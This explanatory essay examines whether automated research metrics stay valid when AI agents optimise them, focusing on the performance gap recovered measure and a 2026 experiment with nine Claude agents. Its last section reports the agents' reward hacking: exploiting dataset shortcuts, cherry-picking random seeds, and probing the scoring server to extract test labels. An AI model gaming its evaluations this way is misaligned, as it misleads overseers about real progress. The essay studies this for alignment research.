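# Do automated research metrics still measure the intended goal when AI systems optimise against them?

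## Metrics, goals and automated researchers

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes methods, runs experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. It tries to improve a numerical metric, or proxy, such as a program's running time or the share of test questions a model gets right. The metric usually stands for something else that the people who set the task want, which is the intended goal. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments in a few days can improve a metric a lot, and this may or may not advance the intended goal.

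By the 1970s, economists and social scientists had already noticed that a statistic often becomes less informative once people use it to guide decisions. Automated research speeds up this process. The problem is harder in AI safety because researchers often have no other safe way to check whether the goal has been met.

### The research loop

A simple working example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. In March 2026 he described giving a coding agent the training code of a small language model, about 630 lines of Python, and letting it run for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. Karpathy then applied the same changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

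The analyst Janakiram MSV identified three parts of this set-up: one file that the agent may edit, one metric that a program can test objectively, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

1. The agent proposes a change, drawing on what earlier runs showed.
2. It edits the code and runs the experiment.
3. A scoring program returns a number.
4. The agent keeps the change if the number improved, drops it if not, and starts again.

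Researchers call this hill-climbing. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for improving models through repeated experiments. Those methods mostly vary settings at random or by evolutionary rules, whereas a language model can read papers, form hypotheses and write any code. This freedom makes the search stronger, but it also creates more ways to get a high score, including some that nobody anticipated when writing the scoring program.

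Larger set-ups have the same basic parts: an optimiser, a metric, a feedback channel and the people who set the task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the optimiser. Each copy worked in a sandbox and shared its findings on a common forum. The metric was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak teacher's performance and a fully supervised strong model's that is closed when only the teacher supervises the strong model. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would with full supervision. A remote server provided feedback by returning a PGR score for each idea. Human researchers chose the problem, the models and the metric, and gave each copy a deliberately vague starting direction.

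The feedback channel determines what the optimiser can learn about the score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents a research task as $(M_0, O, E_{dev}, E_{test})$. $M_0$ is the code or data that the agent may change, and $O$ is the objective, which defines what counts as better. The agent may consult the development evaluator $E_{dev}$ freely during its search. The test evaluator $E_{test}$ applies the same objective to different evidence, and the agent may not use it to decide what to explore. A method that raises the development score counts as a success only if it also raises the test score.

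This arrangement detects methods that only fit quirks of the development data. It protects much less against a badly chosen objective, because both evaluators compute the same one.

### Automated research in 2026

AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) had reported OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

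METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

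The agents are much better at some parts of research than at others. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) list optimising defined metrics among the things AI can already do. Their organisation, Epoch AI, then gave recent models a more open problem: discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. For now, people largely choose the metrics and agents do more and more of the work of optimising against them, so a badly chosen metric misdirects more work than it used to.

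OpenAI has the same trouble measuring its own acceleration. It can easily count the code its researchers produce, but it says such figures are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

### What the number stands for

A school exam shows the difference between a metric and a goal. A teacher wants pupils to understand fractions but cannot observe understanding directly, so the teacher sets twenty questions. Among pupils who have followed ordinary lessons, those who understand more will mostly score higher, so the mark is a fair guide. Suppose a tutor then notices from past papers that the same five kinds of question come up every year, and drills pupils in the steps for those five. Their marks rise, but their understanding may improve only a little or not at all, even though the exam is the same one that worked well before.

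The tutor did what the marks rewarded, and no one cheated. An automated researcher is in much the same position, except that it can try hundreds of ways of teaching in the time the tutor takes to try one.

Research metrics are often more than one step removed from the goal. Karpathy wrote that an agent swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and that a proxy that is more efficient to evaluate, such as the result of training a smaller network, would also work. Anyone who uses such a proxy relies on the small network's result to predict the large network's score, and on that score to predict whether the large model is useful.

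The distance between metric and goal is greater with PGR. The agents raise a score on particular datasets with two particular models, but the experimenters hope to learn about weak-to-strong supervision in general, which means training a stronger model with labels or judgements from a weaker one. Their ultimate aim is to find out how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

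### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once people optimise it as a target. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. That quantity can be measured in several ways, depending on which bank deposits are counted, and each country tended to choose the total that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation.

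By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the damage. But in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the totals the authorities had chosen as targets.

Goodhart made this point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart intended this as a humorous, throwaway line, and has acknowledged that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

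McIntyre (2000) cites one explanation of how a monetary target can fail, which is that financial institutions can easily create new types of asset, so when a central bank restrains one kind of money, business moves to another that the target does not cover. According to Goodhart, authorities also want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may not act when they notice manipulation. A laboratory whose agents report a steadily rising score could be similarly tempted to ignore manipulation.

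The best-known wording of the law came later, from the anthropologist Strathern (1997). *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, followed the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin in stating it more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so allows no exceptions, which is more than the evidence supports. For example, Karpathy's agent optimised against one measure for two days, and its changes still sped up a larger model.

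Neither wording is enough to determine how closely a metric will still track its goal in a particular case. That depends on how the metric and the goal are related and on how strongly the system optimises the metric.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

An agent can optimise only where something returns a score. In November 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as a spectrum. At the crisp end are tasks such as proving a mathematical result, where the criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about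 them.

According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so benchmarks seldom include them, and the post warns that benchmarks therefore tend to overestimate what models can do.

People do some fuzzy tasks well. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people routinely do it correctly. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and they find many of these in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

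Their explanation starts from the lack of a direct test for safety. A team can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating, but it cannot safely give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm to see whether the model would take it. Researchers therefore use proxies. They test models for honesty, probe the activity inside them, build "model organisms" (models with a flaw deliberately implanted for study) and try out techniques on weaker, safer systems. Someone must then judge what the results imply for the powerful model, which is also a fuzzy task.

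PGR is a crisp measure of this kind. Anthropic framed weak-to-strong supervision as a crisp task so that it could automatically and reliably tell whether the agents had made progress. It acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and it considers most alignment problems much less neat. Linking a PGR score to the fuzzy question of whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves takes human judgement, and an agent can raise the score enormously without doing anything to support that judgement.

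There is still a reasonable case for measuring more safety research with numbers. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that "number-go-up" tasks suit delegation, even to AI systems that people do not trust, because anyone can check how well the work went. Delegating them would free human researchers to design new metrics and interpret surprising results. But frmsaul grants that people must still decide which metrics are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to quantify, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. PGR is an attempt to measure something very close to this.

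### Three questions about a metric

To ask whether a metric is "good" is to run together three questions that need different evidence:

- Was the metric valid before optimisation? That is, did higher scores go with more of the intended goal among methods that nobody had selected for their score?
- Does it stay valid under optimisation, among the methods that a search has picked out because they score well?
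- If it stopped being valid, could anyone tell?

The central banks of the 1970s had good evidence of validity before optimisation, because they chose the money supply total with the best record in past data. That total still became unreliable once it was a target. The banks could see the failure because they could still observe incomes and prices directly. The teacher can similarly ask a pupil to explain a fraction aloud, and an engineer who doubts a gain in training speed on a small model can time a large one.

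Alignment research often lacks such direct observation. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a research programme whose researchers know they have found no solution from one that produces convincing results with critical, undetected errors. The second outcome is more dangerous because the developers would deploy the system. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's special relativity forced them to give it up. Physicists could wait for that correction, but a mistake about a dangerous AI system might be discovered only when the system causes harm.

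Bowkis and colleagues also expect optimisation to make errors harder to detect. If agents learn from human approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the remaining ones concentrate where reviewers are least likely to look. This argument rests more on incentives than on measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt that reviewers will keep catching errors as well as they have in the past.

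Whether a metric stays valid under optimisation is a separate question from whether anyone can tell. A failure does limited harm if somebody notices it, since they can discard the result and repair the metric. But when a metric stays valid and nobody can confirm it, a laboratory doesn't know whether to rely on the method it has found. Even before optimisation, it takes some work to establish whether PGR is valid, because the score depends on the performance of a weak teacher and of two differently trained versions of a strong model.

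## Performance gap recovered: what the number measures and assumes

PGR comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studies how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. AI companies train their models partly on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They may not be able to if they have to rate a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman system. Researchers had no such system to experiment on, so the paper proposed an analogy in which a small language model stands in for the human and a larger one for the superhuman system.

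The large model could learn to copy the small one, mistakes included, since the training rewards this. But pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, may already have taught it to do the task. In that case, the small model's labels only have to bring out that ability. PGR measures how far the result is from mere copying.

### The three training runs

Each experiment starts from a dataset that comes with correct answers.

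1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it further) on half of the data, using the correct answers. This is the weak teacher, and its test score is the weak performance, $w$. The teacher then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student, and its test score is the weak-to-strong performance, $s$.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the strong ceiling performance, $c$.

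$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 0.75. PGR would be negative if the student did worse than its teacher, and above 1 if the student beat the ceiling model.

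Calculating PGR requires correct answers, even though the student never trains on them. This means nobody can calculate it when people supervise a superhuman system on tasks they cannot check.

A method can also end up using the correct answers. Students often improve early in training and then get worse as they start to fit the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, PGR on language tasks was about 10 percentage points higher than when they used the teacher's labels. They call this cheating and do not count it as a valid method, but they did check their methods against the correct answers many times during development. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

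### How the ratio behaves

Dividing by the gap puts results on a common scale, since a gain of four points is impressive if only five were available. It also magnifies errors. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by $1/(c-w)$, which is 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and 0.20 when it is 5. For small errors in the other two scores, the effect depends on PGR itself:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial c} = -\frac{\text{PGR}}{c-w}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial w} = -\frac{1-\text{PGR}}{c-w}$$

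As PGR approaches 1, it depends less on the teacher's score and nearly as much on the ceiling's score as on the student's. If poor training leaves the ceiling model in the example above at 76% instead of 80%, PGR rises to 15/16, or 0.94, although the student is the same. A team that tunes its student for weeks but trains the ceiling model once on default settings will tend to overstate its PGR.

Students can exceed the ceiling in practice. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on grade-school maths problems, with a smaller Llama model as the teacher. Their method raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 7% to 120%, so the student beat the ceiling model, which had trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) suggests that models may learn more easily from solutions that resemble their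 own, even when some steps are wrong. This may explain the result, because Shi and colleagues trained their final student partly on answers from an earlier version of itself.

The reported figures also imply that only about 5.6 percentage points separated the teacher from the ceiling. The test had 1,319 questions, so chance alone gives the student's accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points. Dividing that by the gap gives a standard error of about 0.19 in PGR.

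When the teacher outscores the ceiling model, the formula's denominator is negative, so better students get lower scores. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, found such a case on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the teacher scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. A student trained on all the teacher's labels scored 86.6%, while one trained on the more reliable labels scored 90.0%. The formula would give the worse student a PGR of about 9.3 and the better one −2, so an optimiser maximising PGR would choose the worse student. Guo and Yang call the metric invalid in such cases and leave the entries blank. On a maths test where their ceiling model scored one point above the teacher, a student that scored 2.4 points below the teacher had a PGR of −2.43.

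Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing two models that are far apart, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did for the runs in which Claude agents optimised PGR. But even with a wide gap, a higher PGR need not mean a better student. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used one teacher, with an accuracy of 56.6%, for two different students:

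| Student | Accuracy | Ceiling | Gain over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| Larger model | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

The larger model gained more and ended up more accurate, but it also had a larger gap to close. Readers therefore need to see the three scores used to calculate a PGR as well as the PGR itself.

### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

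In their main 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The models' pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. Simple training on the teacher's labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students. An added "confidence loss" did much better. It trains the student partly on the teacher's labels and partly on the student's own predictions:

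$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two predictions. $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. A larger $\alpha$ makes it easier for the student to disagree with its teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The rounding rule assumes that half of the answers are "yes", which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. That gave the student a little information about the correct answers beyond the teacher's labels, though it usually made little difference.

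The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. It fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on language tasks. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, gave better results.

The last task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Developers then use its predictions to train the chatbot. This task was the closest to how companies align their models, and it had the worst results, with PGR usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

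No method worked everywhere, and later work has found the same. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the confidence loss with GPT-2 as the teacher and the larger Qwen-14B as the student. PGR was 61% on science questions but −11% on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset. With a better teacher, Qwen-1.8B, PGR on BoolQ rose to 33%. On the science questions, the better teacher raised the student's accuracy from 82.2% to 89.5%, but PGR fell from 61% to 59%. A PGR therefore describes a particular combination of method, dataset and two models, and it can change sign when any of these changes.

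### When a student outperforms its teacher

Performance gap recovered depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and was far more accurate than its labels. When the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, it hardly improved on the teacher.

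Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, derive a formula for this effect. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression in which each model uses a limited set of features of the data. The teacher's features span $d_w$ dimensions and the student's $d_s$, with an overlap of $k$. The teacher learns from $n$ examples with noisy labels and then labels $N$ new ones. When noise is the main source of error, the student's expected error is

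$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{k + (d_w - k)\, d_s/N}{n - d_w - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. To get the teacher's error, replace everything above the long fraction line with $d_w$. The student inherits the errors that lie in the shared features, and extra labels do not remove them. Errors in features that only the teacher uses look like random noise to the student, and they average out as $N$ grows. For example, a teacher might recognise a make of car by its bodywork and a student by its logo. The teacher's mistakes about bodywork have little to do with logos, so the student has trouble learning them.

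So the most accurate teacher is not always the most useful one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where the student inherits only the errors it can represent. Changing which errors the student can represent can change which teacher is best, even if every teacher's accuracy stays the same.

More data from the teacher helps only if the student cannot copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Similarly, under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers.

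Under other assumptions the gains can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study simple two-layer networks and find conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others under which the improvement is smaller or absent. With quadratic scaling, PGR can rise because the teacher is better, even if the method is unchanged. If the student's error is exactly the square of the teacher's and the ceiling model makes almost no errors, a teacher with an error of 0.2 gives a PGR of 0.8, and a teacher with an error of 0.1 gives 0.9.

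These theories mostly assume that the teacher labels the kind of data it trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and then used it to label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training under such conditions. This is a serious weakness because people who supervise very capable systems will probably face unfamiliar material often. Jeon and colleagues reduced it by using several teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each.

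### Companion measures

PGR compares the student with its teacher. But anyone who has enough correct answers to train a teacher could use them to train the strong model directly. Dong and colleagues make this comparison with the outperforming ratio (OPR):

$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{error of the strong model trained on the } n \text{ original labels}}{\text{error of the student}}$$

If OPR is below 1, direct training gives a better model and takes less computation.

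The two measures can disagree. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with $d_s = 100$ and $d_w = 200$. For those values, with $n = 400$ and $N = 10{,}000$, their formulas give a PGR of 0.95 (calculated from errors instead of accuracies) and an OPR of 5.6 if the models share 10 dimensions, so weak supervision is clearly worthwhile. If the models share 90 dimensions, PGR is still 0.55 but OPR is only 0.73. The student then recovers more than half of the gap but remains worse than a strong model trained on the teacher's 400 examples. OPR is less useful on tasks where nobody can supply correct answers.

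Comparing the student with the strong model before fine-tuning is also useful. Burns and colleagues report that in chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR cannot show this because its formula does not include the original model's score.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a measure of roughly how much of what the strong model represents internally is missing from the weak one. The measure correlates strongly with the student's error, so it might help researchers choose a teacher without first training a student. The correlation might not hold under a search for methods that improve the measure.

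### From a high PGR to supervising more capable AI

We can conclude from a high PGR that a method would help people supervise more capable AI only if we accept several further claims, and the experiment tests only some of them.

| Claim | Status | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The student beat its teacher on this test | Measured | The two scores, within sampling error |
| The ceiling is the best the strong model can do | Assumed | The students of Shi and colleagues beat theirs |
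| Weak supervision brought out what the strong model knew | Assumed | On maths and coding, the agents of Wen and colleagues found solutions that used neither |
| The method works on other data and models | Measurable, with mixed results | Lang and colleagues; Jeon and colleagues |
| Human errors affect a student as a small model's errors do | Assumed | Equally accurate labels can give very different results |
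| Superhuman models will learn as today's strong models do | Assumed | The imitation test below |
| The student's judgements hold up under optimisation | Assumed | Burns and colleagues left this open |

Burns and colleagues openly state their assumptions about future models. One concern is that a superhuman model might learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one, because training on human writing will probably make it very good at predicting what people say. The students in their experiments had no such practice at predicting small models, and the larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors.

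To see how much this matters, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to every question. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with simple training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a future model would have to predict its supervisor's opinion rather than read it in the question. Still, a method with a PGR of 0.8 can lose nearly all of its benefit when one assumption fails.

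Pretraining may also have given the strong models the answers. Simple science questions like those in the tests very likely appear somewhere in GPT-4's training data, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from. Knowledge that a model has worked out for itself may be harder to elicit. The image experiment eases this concern somewhat, because its students saw no classification labels during pretraining and still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap. But people can do that task well, so it does not test superhuman knowledge.

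Burns and colleagues also left open how robust their methods are to optimisation pressure. They measured only how accurately their reward models predicted human preferences, and did not go on to train a chatbot to produce responses that those models score highly. Developers normally do this further training, and the chatbot may find responses that the reward model gets wrong. The paper's broader plan for alignment assumes either that a small amount of optimisation will be enough or that somebody can make the student's judgements robust to more.

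An automated researcher searches for training methods with a high PGR, so it optimises the metric itself as well as any model that the methods produce. Burns and colleagues tried about a dozen kinds of method by hand, many of which did not help. A search over hundreds of experiments has many more chances to find a method that scores well because of a lucky test sample or a pattern in the data unrelated to the teacher.

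## Nine Claude agents optimising performance gap recovered

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported that nine Claude agents running such a search reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 in five days, while two researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents also cheated in four ways nobody had predicted, and one of their better methods gave no clear improvement on a production model.

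The experiment was meant to test agents rather than PGR. The question was whether they could take over well-specified alignment problems and leave people free for vaguer ones, and answering it required a problem with a score. Three months earlier, Jan Leike, one of the five authors, had argued in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers had made progress measurable in several areas, including weak-to-strong generalisation, where the measure was PGR.

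### The set-up

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two openly available models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the teacher does better than guessing, the gap between the two is large, and a training run takes less than two hours.

They built three tasks, each a choice between two answers. Every task had an in-distribution test, with new questions like those in the training data, and an out-of-distribution test, with questions that were harder or came from another source.

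| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two responses do people prefer? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths: is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, a US school competition |
| Coding: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

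Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. They made sure that a model could not solve them just by recalling its pretraining data, and they removed patterns that might give answers away. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from how hard the problem looked.

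The researchers also removed the correct answers to all training and test questions from the agents' sandboxes. The agents could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked.

The agents iteratively optimised their methods on the chat task only. On maths and coding, they kept finding ways to score well that used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's own abilities, so the researchers used those two tasks only to test finished methods.

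Besides the shared forum, each agent had code for training models and for the methods the researchers had already tried, and it could download the other agents' code. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow. In development runs, a fixed sequence of steps had led agents to start full-scale training on untested ideas, whereas agents without one tended to run a small experiment first.

The researchers also compared agents with an evolutionary search, which selects and varies ideas according to their PGR alone. Such a search may abandon a promising method because of one bad setting, whereas an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. These observations, which Wen and colleagues did not confirm at full scale, suggest that an agent puts more pressure on a metric than older search methods do because it uses much more information than the score.

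### The human baseline

Two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first trains the student on all of the teacher's labels, and the second uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. The third draws out the student's own judgements without any labels, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method scored 0.23 on the chat task.

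The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

A low score for human-designed methods fits earlier results from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It tried several changes to weak-to-strong training, with Qwen1.5-0.5B as one of its models. Students reliably outperformed their teachers across 21 language datasets, but the changes mostly didn't help. Only one, a version of the confidence loss, showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

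The agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' score of 0.23 are not directly comparable, because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, started with the researchers' code and had far more working hours. A fairer test would give people the same freedom and the same number of scored attempts as the agents.

People also contributed to the agents' result by assigning starting directions, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without such directions soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a student learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, this team reached almost three times the human baseline, which means a PGR of just under 0.7. The directions therefore seem to have raised the PGR by more than 0.25, although some of the difference may be due to chance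 because only two teams were compared.

The 0.97 may also be partly due to lucky scoring. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) acknowledge this bias in a later experiment with around 150 scored methods, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents were just piling up tricks that suited one dataset. They measured the length of each method's code and had Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This suggests the agents were not just piling up tricks, but it does not rule out overfitting, since a short program can also score well because of a lucky training run.

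### How two of the methods work

The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One of the simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate.

Another, called Overlap Density, scored 0.75 by training only on examples whose labels fit the way the strong model internally groups the data. The authors give it as an example of an "alien" idea that people might not have had. Human researchers had already used the term itself in 2024, for a property of training data that helps to predict weak-to-strong generalisation.

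The method that the researchers later tried on a production model scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as a noisy channel, meaning a source that gives wrong answers at some rate, and estimates which answers are wrong.

1. The agent's program asks the strong model, before any training, which of two responses is better. It uses several wordings and both orders of the responses, and records how strongly the model leans each way.
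2. For each question it notes the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features it estimates how often the teacher errs on questions of that kind. It has no correct answers to learn from, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning to get a probability that each response is the better one.
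5. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and recalculates the probabilities. It does this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the probability that response A is better according to the strong model alone. Let $t$ be the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and $f$ the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher picks B, the probability that A is nevertheless better is

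$$P(\text{A better} \mid \text{teacher picks B}) = \frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.3. If the strong model gives A a probability of $\pi = 0.9$, the result is 0.72 and the method rejects the teacher's label. If the strong model gives both answers equal probability, with $\pi = 0.5$, the result is 0.22 and the method keeps the teacher's label. So the method can correct labels only where the strong model already favours the right answer fairly clearly.

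The highest-scoring of the five methods, at 0.93, relies even more on the strong model. It starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The method uses the probe to find a pattern that reverses when the two responses swap places, as a judgement of which response is better would. This step needs no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the pattern means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most questions.

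The method then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agree, sharply discounts the others, and trains the student briefly on the result. After that comes an evolution strategy. The program makes small random changes to the student's added weights, tries each change in both directions, and moves towards whichever works better. It judges "better" on 200 unlabelled training examples at a time, with this score:

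$$\text{fitness} = \text{average of } \big(1 - |p - (1 - q)|\big) \cdot |2p - 1|$$

$p$ is the probability the student gives to the response shown first, and $q$ is the probability it gives to the response shown first after the two are swapped. A student that prefers the same response in either order, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, gets 0.8. One that prefers whichever response comes first, with $p = q = 0.9$, gets 0.16. The method repeats the process with 16 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run) and averages the students' predictions after dropping the outliers.

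This last stage of training does not use the teacher's labels. The teacher has helped to orient the probe and weight the examples, but much of the training makes the student's own judgements confident and consistent. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed this kind of method, and it is a sensible way to draw out a model's existing knowledge. However, it makes a PGR of 0.93 less informative about how much a weak supervisor's judgement can achieve.

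The fitness score is also a proxy, used within the larger proxy of performance gap recovered. A student that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly consistent and could be very confident, even when its judgements were wrong. The method works only if earlier training has already brought the student close to the right judgements.

### Four kinds of reward hacking

The agents found shortcuts in the datasets. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, probably because sound solutions reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. One agent therefore skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. In coding, the researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would bias the data, but this created a new pattern that an agent exploited. It worked out how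 to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones.

The agents also selected lucky training runs. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce slightly different student models. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the cycle. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents similar behaviour in an agent running on another model, GLM-5.2, which made 128 calls to a scoring server to tune its classifiers' thresholds on hidden test data.

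In a more deliberate trick, the agents extracted correct answers from the server. An agent can submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version with the higher PGR contains the correct answer. The agents used this method to get the labels for the five test questions where they estimated their predictions were least certain.

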